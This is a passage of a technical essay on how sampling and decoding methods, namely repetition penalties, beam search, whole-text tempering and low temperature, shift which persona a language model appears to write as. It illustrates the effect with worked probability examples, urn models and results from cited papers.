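The more consistent the captain has been, the more the penalty suppresses his usual words. After three replies that open with "Ahoy", the model assigns a probability of 98% to the captain and 79% to another "Ahoy", but the penalty reduces the chance that the decoder writes one to 32%. If the decoder writes a new greeting, that raises the probability the model gives the mate.

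Averaging over all the ways the conversation can go gives these beliefs in the captain:

| Replies so far | Exact sampling | Presence penalty, 0.69 | Frequency penalty, 0.69 | Ban on any second "Ahoy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The captain persona can persist under this presence penalty. Once the model assigns it a probability near one, "Ahoy" still opens two thirds of the replies, which is enough to keep that probability high. The frequency penalty, by contrast, grows with each use of "Ahoy" until the word is rare in every conversation, and the probability of the captain eventually approaches zero.

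The same applies to a narrator who always calls a character by name, or an assistant who puts every answer under the same headings. It even applies to punctuation, since a writer of short sentences uses more full stops and so builds up a larger penalty on them.

The size of the effect depends on how many recent tokens the penalty counts. Chen and Wang note that llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, counts only the last 64 by default, so a captain who says "Ahoy" once every hundred tokens would not be penalized for the word. But a window this short also makes the penalty less effective against loops. With this window, a frequency penalty of 0.5 left 56% to 99% of the repeated passages inescapable in ten of the eleven models.

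### Consistency against loops

A repetition penalty can remove a character's catchphrase, but a loop damages the persona more. Once a story's captain and mate are both repeating the same sentence, the text no longer distinguishes them, and the model becomes more likely to continue as a writer who only repeats. A penalty that prevents the loop may therefore preserve more of a character than it removes.

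In experiments with structured output, repetition penalties have both hurt and helped. Hollows tested 200 real specifications for JSON, a data format that reuses the same punctuation and field names throughout. A CTRL penalty of 1.3 reduced the share of valid outputs that matched the specification from 97% to 23%. In Chen and Wang's tests on Qwen3-4B, which often looped, a milder penalty of 1.1 raised the share of valid JSON from 26.7% to 51.1% and reduced the number of texts that looped to the length limit from 59 to 22.

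Lazaridis and colleagues report a result closer to the persona question, in which a CTRL penalty of 1.3 changed the refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". The reply was still a refusal, so this isn't evidence that the model had switched to a more compliant persona. But the penalty had replaced a word in the assistant's usual phrasing, and the model would condition on the odd wording from then on.

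The same penalty disrupted code. In 22 of 30 attempts at one program, the text ran to the length limit with worsening syntax, and in one case the model invented a command to replace a correct one it had already used. A penalty of 1.15 didn't affect the code.

These experiments measured loops, formats and correct answers. They support the claim that penalties disrupt useful repetition, but the drift away from the captain is still a prediction based on the arithmetic.

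Newer penalties use longer matches, which are meant to distinguish loops from ordinary reuse. DRY, which is popular among people who run models locally, penalises a token that would extend a repetition of earlier text, and the penalty grows with the length of the match. It reduces looping, but Chen and Wang found that it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

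Their alternative penalises a token only if the same 24 preceding tokens have already led to it at least twice. A verbatim loop would soon trigger this penalty, but a captain who says "Ahoy" in reply to different messages normally would not. Across five models, the number of structured texts that looped to the limit fell from 319 to 1 out of 1,800, and mathematical accuracy stayed at its usual level on the two models tested. The penalty still impaired deliberate copying, with successes on a strict copying test falling from 126 to 76 out of 160 for one model and from 120 to 62 for the other.

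## Beam search and other methods that favour probable whole sequences

Temperature, truncation and repetition penalties change the odds of the next token without accounting for the text that could follow it. Beam search compares sequences of many tokens, and some newer samplers sharpen the distribution over complete texts. These methods can favour a persona to which the model assigns a very low probability, if that persona's text is easy to predict.

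### How beam search works

To find the most probable continuation of a prompt, a decoder would have to compare all of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible texts of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). Beam search therefore follows only a fixed number of candidates, *k*, known as the beam width:

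1. Start with the prompt as the only candidate, with a score of 0.
2. Extend each candidate by every token in the vocabulary, and add the log-probability of the new token to the candidate's score.
3. Keep the *k* candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest. A candidate that has reached the end token stays in the competition but grows no longer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidate with the highest score is complete, then return it.

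A candidate's score is the logarithm of its probability as a whole. With *k* = 1, the procedure is greedy choice.

Beam search is biased towards short texts because every extra token lowers the score. Many systems correct for this with length normalisation, which divides each score by the text's length. Suppose a curt persona's reply has three tokens and a total probability of 1%, while a chatty persona's reply has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, for a total of 0.12%. The curt reply has the higher plain score, but after division by length the chatty reply scores higher, with −0.22 per token against −1.54. Stahlberg and Byrne note that length normalisation has no justification in probability theory, and that it often works for only one beam width unless developers retune it.

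Beam search is deterministic, so a given prompt always produces the same text, *y*. The expected belief in persona *i* is therefore the belief after that text, *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*y*)/*p*(*y*). No other texts offset a rise in this belief, so it can go from 1% to 100% in every run.

### An improbable persona with the most probable text

Suppose a prompt fits two personas that never write the same text. The majority persona has a weight of 0.99 and chooses between two words with equal probability at every step. The minority persona has a weight of 0.01 and is more predictable, writing one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time.

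The model assigns a probability of 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ to the majority's most likely text of *n* tokens and 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ to the minority's.

| Length in tokens | Majority's likeliest text | Minority's likeliest text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.0066 |
| 7 | 0.0077 | 0.0048 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0043 |
| 20 | 0.0000009 | 0.0012 |

For texts of eight or more tokens, the single most probable text is in the minority persona. The majority persona is still 99 times as likely overall, but its probability is spread over 256 different eight-token texts. Exact sampling would produce the minority persona in one text out of 100, while a search that always found the most probable text would produce it every time.

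A much smaller starting weight would only delay this. The weight enters the probability once, whereas the advantage of 0.9 over 0.5 multiplies with every token. A minority persona with a starting weight of one in a million would have the most probable text at lengths of 24 tokens or more.

Greedy choice never finds that text, because the majority's first word has probability 0.495 and the minority's has 0.009. A narrow beam usually misses it too. At seven tokens, all 128 of the majority's possible texts are more probable than the minority's best one, so a beam of 128 or fewer candidates has discarded the minority persona by then. A beam of 129 keeps the minority's best text and returns it at eight tokens.

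The beam width needed to keep the minority's opening depends on how the majority distributes its probability. If the majority gave one word 50% at each step and spread the other 50% over hundreds of rare words, a beam of two would be enough. Moving from greedy choice to the narrowest possible beam would then change the persona.

Some systems instead draw several complete texts and keep the most probable one. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) notes that the result approaches the most probable possible text as the number of draws grows. In the example with two even choices, the most probable of 100 exactly sampled 20-token texts comes from the minority persona about 58% of the time.

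### When better search made translations worse

Machine translation researchers encountered a version of this problem years before chatbots. They used beam search as their standard decoder, and had assumed that many translations were bad because beam search failed to find the most probable translation.

Stahlberg and Byrne tested this with an exact search. Adding a token can only lower a text's score, so their program could abandon any partial translation that scored below the best complete one found so far. They ran it on a model translating 2,169 English news sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

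| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger model did better, but 25.8% of its most probable translations were still empty.

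An empty translation can be the most probable output even when its probability is very low. If a model gives the end token a probability of only 0.1% at the start, and gives each token of a good 40-token translation a probability of 80%, the good translation has a total probability of about 0.013%. The empty text is more probable because it is a single text, while the other 99.9% of the probability is divided among countless different wordings, so the persona with the most predictable text is a writer who says nothing.

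These models are old and much smaller than current ones, and Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as a modelling error. Sentences in their test set had real translations, so even a 0.1% probability for an empty one would be too high. But in the main example, the most probable text would come from the wrong persona even if the model's predictions were perfectly accurate.

The result left unexplained why beam search worked so well when it usually failed to find the most probable text. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) argue in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* that it solves a different problem. They prove that greedy choice maximises a text's log-probability minus an overwhelming penalty for any token more surprising (less probable) than the best available one. Beam search does the same for a set of candidates, so surprise tends to be spread evenly through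 the texts it produces. According to a hypothesis in cognitive science, human speakers also prefer to spread surprise evenly.

Their experiments fit this explanation. On 1,000 English sentences translated into French, plain beam search scored 36.42 BLEU at width 5, 32.83 at width 100 and 14.66 at width 500. When they added penalties for surprising or uneven text, the score at width 500 stayed around 36. They tested only translation, where the source sentence fixes most of the content.

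Such a penalty discourages text like the minority's in the main example, where the first token has a surprise of 4.7 nats and each later one only 0.1. The majority's text has a surprise of about 0.7 nats at every token. An exact search chooses the minority's text because the low surprise of the later tokens makes up for the high surprise of the first, while a narrow beam discards that text before reaching the later tokens. The same limitation that kept translation systems from producing empty output therefore also keeps the output in the majority persona.

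### Which aims each decoder serves

Trauger and Tewari consider whether a decoder gives the best possible result once the model's next-token predictions have converged to the truth, which depends on how the result is judged. For a user who wants a correct answer, they count the places where a run of *N* tokens in the output differs from the true text. When *N* is 1, this is the number of wrong tokens. When *N* is the full length of the text, a single wrong token makes the whole output count as wrong.

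In the main example, these two versions of correctness favour different personas. If an eight-token text has to be guessed exactly, the best guess is the minority's likeliest text, which is right 0.43% of the time, compared with 0.39% for any of the majority's. The best guess is one of the majority's texts if each correct token scores a point, because it gets about four of the eight tokens right on average, while the minority's text gets fewer than 0.1. Returning the most probable text is therefore the best policy only when the whole text must be exactly right, and it is still wrong more than 99% of the time.

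Trauger and Tewari prove that a decoder guaranteed to find the best output for every possible distribution needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the text's length. Looking further ahead before choosing a token doesn't reliably help, since for some distributions a short look-ahead succeeds and a longer one fails. Beam search returns the best text only if the beginning of that text stays among its candidates at every step.

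For a user who wants new text that resembles the true distribution, the results are reversed. Exact sampling succeeds for every distribution. Any deterministic decoder has an infinite loss unless only one text is possible, because it gives zero probability to texts that occur. Sampling at any temperature other than 1 also fails, unless the true distribution is uniform or allows only one text.

The choice of decoding method often depends on the task. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Tokens* that beam search works well for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, but is less suitable for dialogue and stories. A persona has more room to vary in those open-ended tasks.

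### Tempering the whole text

A decoder can raise the probability of each complete text, rather than each token, to a power *α* and rescale once over all texts. The result is called the power distribution. With *α* = 1, drawing from it is exact sampling, and as *α* grows, it approaches always choosing the most probable text. An *α* of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) shows how applying temperature to whole texts differs from ordinary temperature, which applies to one token at a time. In its example, a model gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 30% each, and an irrelevant answer the other 10%. As the ordinary temperature approaches 0, "close door" disappears, because "tap" begins two answers and has a probability of 60%. When the temperature for whole texts approaches 0, the irrelevant answer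 disappears and the three sensible ones get a third each.

The difference comes from a look-ahead term. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token *x* is proportional to

*p*(*x*)^*α* × Σ_z *p*(*z* | *x*)^*α*

where *z* runs over every possible continuation after *x*. The first factor is ordinary temperature. The second is the look-ahead term, which is 1 if only one continuation is possible and smaller if the probability is spread over many. With *α* = 2, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after "tap" and 1 after "close". Ordinary temperature gives the two words odds of 4 to 1, and the look-ahead term returns them to 2 to 1.

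*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives this decomposition for ordinary language models and notes that the two methods agree at the last token, where there are no later tokens to consider. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, derive it for models that can fill in tokens in any order. They also prove that the power distribution is the best compromise between probable texts and varied ones when *α* sets their relative weight.

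The look-ahead term can reverse the direction of the persona drift. If the personas share no text, whole-text tempering gives persona *i* a weight proportional to

*w*ᵢ^*α* × Σ_y *p*ᵢ(*y*)^*α*

The sum is over all complete texts *y*, and it is larger for a more predictable persona. In the main example with *α* = 2, each token multiplies the sum by 0.5 for the majority persona and by 0.82 for the minority persona.

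| Length of the complete text | Minority's share, exact sampling | Temperature 0.5, token by token | Whole-text tempering, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 8 tokens | 1% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 20 tokens | 1% | 0.02% | 67% |
| 30 tokens | 1% | 0.02% | 99.6% |

Ordinary temperature almost eliminates the minority persona at the first token, but with whole-text tempering of the same nominal strength, that persona produces most texts longer than 18 tokens.

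For personas that share text, the drift formula still applies, with complete texts in place of tokens and a reweighting ratio proportional to *p*(*y*)^(*α* − 1). As with temperature, slight sharpening helps a persona whose entropy and KL divergence from the mixture add up to less than average. The divergence over a whole text is at most −ln *w*ᵢ, because the mixture gives every text at least *w*ᵢ times the probability that persona *i* gives it. For a persona with a weight of 1%, the limit is 4.6 nats. Entropy has no such limit and usually grows with length. So however unusual a persona is, it will gain in a long enough text if it stays more predictable than the others.

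### Samplers for the sharpened distribution

Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because that would require summing over all texts. Shih and colleagues fine-tune a model to imitate it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, leave the model unchanged and use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method that needs only the ratios between probabilities.

Their program writes the text in blocks of 192 tokens, drawing each block at a low temperature. After each new block, it makes ten attempts to revise the text so far. An attempt picks a random position, rewrites everything from there on, and replaces the old version with the new one with probability

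min(1, [*p*(new)/*p*(old)]^*α* × [chance of proposing old from new / chance of proposing new from old])

The first ratio favours more probable texts. The second corrects for low-temperature sampling proposing some texts more often than others. With enough attempts, the results would follow the power distribution exactly.

Karan and Du used *α* = 4 and compared the method with ordinary temperature and with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. For the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report these scores on competition mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval):

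| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, without any training. But ordinary low-temperature sampling accounts for about three quarters of the gain in each case, and power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens.

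*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) describes a method that is faster than Karan and Du's and closer to beam search. It extends many candidates in parallel at a temperature of 1/*α* and gives each a weight, which falls whenever the next-token prediction is uncertain. From time to time, it duplicates some candidates and drops others. Unlike beam search, it chooses them at random in proportion to their weights, so candidates with high weights tend to be duplicated and those with low weights tend to be dropped. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% with this method and 70.6% with Karan and Du's. The new method took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Karan and Du's took 28 times as long.

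Either method may miss a persona like the minority in the main example. With *α* = 2, each candidate is drawn at a temperature of 0.5 and has only a 0.02% chance of starting with one of the minority's words, so the chance that at least one of 64 candidates does so is about 1%. Azizi and colleagues also propose raising *α* gradually from 1, so that the candidates can explore before the sharpening begins. This would increase the chance to 47%, although the method might still drop the candidate before the predictability of its later words could count in its favour. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers do not reproduce the power distribution accurately with realistic amounts of computing, so a real sampler may suppress a persona that its target distribution favours.

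Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the model's own distribution mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens, and their sampler concentrates its revisions there. If the choice between two personas falls in one of these clusters, the sampler would have more opportunities to switch between them.

Later tests also found limits to the gains in accuracy. *When are likely answers right?* finds that more probable answers are usually more often correct, but that for base models on IFEval, a test of following instructions, they are consistently less often correct. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) shows that power sampling can improve individual answers but worsen the result of a vote among several, because it concentrates on a few dominant texts.

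*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's method on the small base model Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 problems from a mathematics contest, the method and ordinary sampling both got 10.0% correct. On 30 newer problems, the method got 13.8%, about the same as greedy choice. Across the contest problems, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. In a long text, the power distribution would favour a writer who only repeats, because such a writer is extremely predictable. But the sampler also drafts text at a low temperature, which can cause loops by itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

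## How small biases compound when a model reads its own text

The drift formula covers a single token. The effect over a long text is easier to follow if we first hold the decoder's probabilities fixed, then let them respond to the beliefs.

### A source that never changes

Suppose a text consists only of A's and B's, and two personas could be writing it, each with a weight of 0.5. One writes A 60% of the time and the other 90%, so the model predicts A with 75% probability. A decoder that raises this to 80% increases the expected weight of the 90% writer from 0.5 to 0.52.

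Now suppose the decoder keeps drawing A 80% of the time, whatever the model predicts. Each token adds ln(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) to the log-odds of persona *i* over persona *j*. Averaging over tokens from *q* gives

expected change in log-odds = KL(*q*‖*p*ⱼ) − KL(*q*‖*p*ᵢ)

The model therefore drifts toward the persona that better predicts the decoder's text. In this example, the divergence from *q* is 0.0915 nats for the 60% writer and 0.0444 for the 90% writer, so the 90% writer gains 0.0471 nats per token on average. The drift is only two percentage points at the first token, but the model favours the 90% writer in 83% of texts after 200 tokens and in 99.8% after 2,000.

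A change in expected log-odds can be misleading under exact sampling, because the expected belief stays the same. If the text comes from a fixed source instead, the changes in log-odds are independent draws from the same distribution, so their average determines which persona the model eventually favors.

Which writer wins depends on a small difference in the decoder. If it always draws A 75% of the time, the 60% writer gains 0.042 nats per token over the 90% writer and eventually wins. Above about 77.4%, the 90% writer wins instead. A constant 75% matches the model's prediction only at the first token. Under exact sampling, the probability of A would follow the model's belief about the writer, moving towards 60% in half of all texts and 90% in the other half.

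Statisticians call this inference with a misspecified model, because neither persona writes A as often as the source does. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that beliefs in this case concentrate near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the source. Several hypotheses can tie for the smallest divergence, and Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gives an example in which the beliefs never settle on any of them.

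When two personas match the source equally well, the probability the model gives to either one keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. For example, if the source writes A half the time and the personas write it 30% and 70% of the time, each token moves the log-odds up or down by 0.85 with equal probability. Exact sampling rules out such endless swings, because a trader could profit from them by buying when the probability is low and selling when it is high.

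### A source that follows the beliefs

An ordinary decoder computes *q* from the model's current prediction, so *q* changes as the beliefs change. To see the effect, suppose there is a persona for every possible rate of A's, from 0% to 100%, and the model starts out considering all rates equally likely. After *k* A's in *n* tokens, averaging over the personas gives

*p*(A) = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

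The same formula describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, explains that the share of red balls always approaches a fixed value, but that this value is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Economists call this dependence on early chance events lock-in.

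The urn corresponds to exact sampling. Other temperatures change the probability of drawing each letter, but the model still counts the letters the same way.

| Temperature | Chance of drawing A when the model predicts 70% | Long-run share of A | Long-run belief that the author uses one letter over 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | Any value | 20% on average |
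| 2 | 60% | One half | 0% |

The last column starts at 20% for every temperature. Low temperature eliminates all the moderate personas, and high temperature eliminates all the extreme ones. A researcher who only counted A's across many texts would miss this, because A and B are interchangeable in the example and each makes up half of all tokens on average.

The order of the letters also shows that tempered text doesn't come from the personas. Under exact sampling, AAB, ABA and BAA each have a probability of 1/12. At *T* = 0.5, AAB has a probability of 4% and the other two have 5% each. No mixture of personas with fixed letter rates would produce that difference, yet the model infers the same persona probabilities from all three texts.

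### Why the share runs away or returns

Let *x* be the model's current probability of A. After the next token, it changes on average by

(*q*(A) − *x*) / (*n* + 3)

At a temperature of 0.5, a model that predicts A with a probability of 0.7 produces it with a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. The model then reads text in which A tends to appear more often than it predicted, so its prediction rises. When the prediction reaches 0.8, the decoder draws A with a probability of 0.94. The persona closest in KL divergence to *q*, the distribution the decoder samples from, is always more extreme than the model's current estimate. As the model's belief moves towards that persona, *q* moves further in the same direction.

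The share stops moving on average only at a fixed point, where *q*(A) equals *x*. At *T* = 1 every value is a fixed point, so the share can settle anywhere. At any other temperature, the only fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1.

The fixed point at one half is unstable at *T* = 0.5 and stable at *T* = 2. At *T* = 0.5, the decoder draws A 52% of the time when the model gives A a probability of 51%, which moves the share of A further from one half. At *T* = 2, the decoder draws A only 60% of the time when the model gives A a probability of 70%, which moves the share back toward one half.

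Pemantle reviews theorems that prove this. If the probability of drawing red is a continuous function of the share of red balls, the share converges to a fixed point of that function. The share has some chance of settling at a stable fixed point, but random variation keeps it from settling at an unstable one between 0 and 1.

Mailler and Varin (2026) use urns of this kind in *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* to model ants that reinforce scent trails on the way back from food to their nest. They require the slope of the drawing function to be at most 1 at the share's final value. At a share of one half, the slope is 1/*T*, so that share can't last at any temperature below 1.

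Other rules besides temperature have this effect. In one of Pemantle's examples, each new ball takes the majority colour of three balls drawn from the urn. If 70% of the balls are red, the next ball has a 78% chance of being red, and the urn ends up almost entirely one colour.

Top-p at 0.95 leaves the two probabilities unchanged until one letter reaches 95%, then permanently discards the other. In the urn model, this happens in about one text in six. The remaining texts settle on a mix of the two letters, as they would under exact sampling.

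### How quickly a text locks in

At temperature *T*, the odds of drawing A equal the ratio of A balls to other balls in the urn, raised to the power 1/*T*. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) analyses this process and describes a proof that, at temperatures below 1, eventually only one letter is drawn.

The proof gives each letter an alarm clock. When a letter has *j* balls, the average wait until its clock next rings is 1/*j*^(1/*T*). If the process adds a letter whenever its clock rings, each sequence of letters has the same probability as in the urn. At *T* = 0.5, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite, so each clock would ring infinitely often in a finite time. One clock does so before the other, and by then its letter has been added infinitely many times and the other letter only finitely many times.

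At *T* = 1, the waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so neither letter can shut out the other. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) proves that checking whether the sum of the waits is finite is an exact test for a wide class of such processes.

At *T* = 0.5, 54% of texts consist of a single letter from beginning to end, compared with about 0.02% at *T* = 0.9. One letter is still certain to take over eventually at *T* = 0.9, but this may happen extremely slowly. Oliveira shows that the chance of the losing letter appearing more than *n* times falls roughly in proportion to *n*^(1 − 1/*T*). Halving this chance requires doubling *n* at *T* = 0.5 and multiplying *n* by about 500 at *T* = 0.9.

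The drift slows as the text grows, because each new token is a smaller part of the whole. If A makes up 70% of the first 100 tokens at *T* = 0.5, the average drift takes its share to 80% after about 200 tokens, 90% after 470 and 99% after 5,200.

Once one type has a clear lead, it usually keeps it. According to Oliveira, if a large starting collection contains 52% of one type and the power 1/*T* is above 1, that type's share will very probably never fall to 51%. A small imbalance in a long prompt could therefore decide the outcome, even if a reader would hardly notice it.

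Early history can have a lasting effect even when the shares even out. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* reports from earlier work that, for powers between 1/2 and 1 (temperatures between 1 and 2), neither letter takes over, but one eventually stays ahead for good. At temperatures of 2 or more, neither keeps a permanent lead.

### Personas with gaps between them

The urn is unusually easy to push to an extreme because it has a persona for every rate, so a slightly more extreme persona is always available, however far the belief has moved.

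If the 60% and 90% writers are the only candidates, either persona can persist over a wide range of temperatures. Suppose the model is almost certain that the 60% writer is responsible. At *T* = 0.5, the decoder exaggerates that writer's habit and draws A 69% of the time. This is still below 77.4%, so the text remains better evidence for the 60% writer than for the 90% writer, and the persona persists.

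Below a temperature of about 0.33, the decoder would draw A more than 77.4% of the time even when the model starts as the other persona. The text would then count as evidence for the 90% writer, and the model would eventually switch to it. Above about 1.8, a model that starts as the 90% writer would draw A less than 77.4% of the time and eventually switch away. Between those temperatures, the model's belief settles on one of the two personas, and the temperature only changes how often it settles on each.

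In general, a persona can last if its text, as altered by the decoding settings, still resembles that persona more than it resembles any other. Distinct characters should therefore survive a moderate change in temperature better than personas that differ only in degree, such as in how formal or repetitive the author is. We don't know how similar a real model's personas are to one another, and we can't work it out from the urn calculation.

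### Entropy over time in a real model

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested one part of this feedback in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. They generated 20 continuations of web text at each of several temperatures and measured the entropy of the model's prediction at each position. Over the course of the text, entropy stayed roughly flat at *T* = 1, fell at low temperatures, and rose at a high one.

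They suspected that unsurprising tokens make a model more confident about what comes next. To test this, they kept a context fixed, added a single token and measured the entropy of the following prediction. They repeated this with tokens from the most probable to much less likely ones. With *S* for the added token's surprise and *H* for the entropy before it, the results roughly fitted a straight line:

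relative change in entropy ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

Here *a* measures how strongly the model reacts to unexpected tokens, and *β* is the change after a token exactly as surprising as expected. For the base model, *a* was positive and *β* was close to zero.

Under exact sampling (*T* = 1), the average surprise of a token equals the entropy, so changes in entropy cancel out on average. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 75% and 25%, the entropy is 0.56 nats. Sampling at *T* = 0.5 lowers the average surprise, measured with those original probabilities, to 0.40 nats, so entropy tends to fall. Sampling at *T* = 2 raises it to 0.69 nats, so entropy tends to rise.

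G. and Lindsey also found a possible mechanism. They identified patterns of activity inside the network that track how surprising the latest token was, then strengthened or weakened them. Patterns associated with high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and those associated with low surprise reduced it.

The experiment is direct evidence that a decoder's choices can accumulate through the text alone, even in a model without assistant training. It is weaker evidence about personas, because entropy can fall when the model moves towards a more predictable author, but also when the text has made the topic clearer or the model has begun to repeat a phrase. Two very different authors can also be equally predictable.

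The flat line at *T* = 1 also doesn't confirm that persona beliefs are conserved. In the urn, exact sampling conserves every expected belief, but the average entropy still falls from 0.69 nats at the start to 0.50 in the long run because the model learns the author's rate. In web text, the line may stay flat because new subjects add uncertainty as fast as the model resolves the old.

A closer test would identify the apparent writer at several points in each text and use far more than 20 texts per setting. The pattern may also differ in assistants. In the post-trained version of the same model, with chat formatting, *β* was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected. G. and Lindsey link this partly to the model recognising its own text.

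### Retraining on outputs

A model can also be trained on its own text. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that starts with a set of outside examples. The model repeatedly generates an output at some temperature, adds it to the set and retrains on the whole set. Each output's share of the data then follows almost the same equation as the urn.

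The analysis depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the decoder keeps outputs in the same order of probability and either leaves the probabilities unchanged, always makes them more even, or always sharpens them. Temperature meets this condition, but top-k and top-p don't, because they set many unequal probabilities to zero and so lose their order. The second is that after each round of training, the model's probability for each output matches that output's share of the training data to within a small error.

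Under these assumptions, Marchi and colleagues prove the following:

- At *T* = 1, the expected probabilities stay where they started, apart from accumulated training errors.
- Above 1, some outputs may almost disappear, and the rest become about equally likely.
- Below 1, a few outputs take over. As the training error approaches zero, a single output dominates from almost any starting point.

Real models can produce far too many different texts to match the share of each one closely. Marchi and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to broad categories instead, which could include personas. But temperature acts on individual outputs, so it can change how the categories rank by likelihood. The theorem would not cover the earlier example with one hostile opening and ten polite ones, where lowering the temperature made the less likely category the more likely one.

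Bias compounds more slowly through retraining than in context, because a training set is much larger than a conversation. If an urn starts with equal numbers of two colours and sampling is exact, the final share of one colour has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points when the urn starts with two balls, and 0.05 points when it starts with a million. If 51% of a million training examples are A's and the model adds new examples at a temperature of 0.5, the set has to grow to about 110 million examples before A's make up 90% of it.

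The effects of retraining last longer than drift within a context, which disappears when the conversation ends because the network hasn't changed. Retraining changes the probabilities at the start of every later conversation, and exact sampling would then conserve the altered beliefs.

The two processes also depend on different kinds of learning. In context, a model can treat a run of A's as weak evidence if its original training included authors who often change their habits. The theorem rules this out because it requires the retrained model to reproduce the proportions in its data.

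### What can stop the runaway

A deployed model rarely reads only its own text. Users write messages, and agents receive search results, files and the output of programs. In the urn, suppose a fraction *λ* of the tokens comes from outside and contains equal numbers of A's and B's. One half then becomes stable if

*λ* > 1 − *T*

At *T* = 0.9, outside text has to make up more than 10% of the total. At *T* = 0.5, the results are:

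| Share of tokens from outside | Long-run share of A in the whole text |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% or 100% |
| 25% | 15% or 85% |
| 40% | 28% or 72% |
| 50% | 50% |

A small amount of outside text weakens the lock-in without removing it. Marchi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for retraining. Their theorem still holds when each round includes a limited amount of outside data, but in earlier studies they cite, enough fresh data prevented the collapse. *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (2015) describes the same kind of change in an experiment on people voting one after another. The experiment had one stable outcome on one side of a critical value and two on the other.

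Biased outside text can prevent lock-in but still lead to an exaggerated persona. Suppose a user who writes A 60% of the time supplies half the tokens, and the temperature is 0.5. The whole text settles at 75% A's, with the model writing A 90% of the time.

These calculations assume that the model treats every token as evidence about the same author. But chat markers identify the speaker, so a model could track the user's style separately from the assistant's. If it did, ordinary user messages would do little to correct the assistant's drift, although a complaint about its tone might. G. and Lindsey note that they did not test contexts in which a model's own text alternates with tool outputs, so their results can't show which assumption is more accurate for agents.

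Limited context can also weaken a lock-in by removing old evidence. In the urn, suppose the model sees only the last 100 tokens and all of them are A's. At *T* = 0.5, a B appears about once every 10,000 tokens on average, and the chance that another B follows before the first leaves the window is only about 4%. The text can therefore escape eventually, but it will usually return to all A's many times first. In the luigi and waluigi example, forgetting old tokens had the opposite effect and made a permanent change of character more likely.

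A new topic can interrupt the feedback by making the earlier text less relevant to the prediction, like removing balls from the urn. It may also change which persona the decoder favours. For the writers who choose A 60% and 90% of the time, drawing A 80% of the time favours the 90% writer by 0.047 nats per token, while drawing it 75% of the time favours the 60% writer by 0.042. If a text is split equally between these two rates, the drifts nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.002 nats per token toward the 90% writer.

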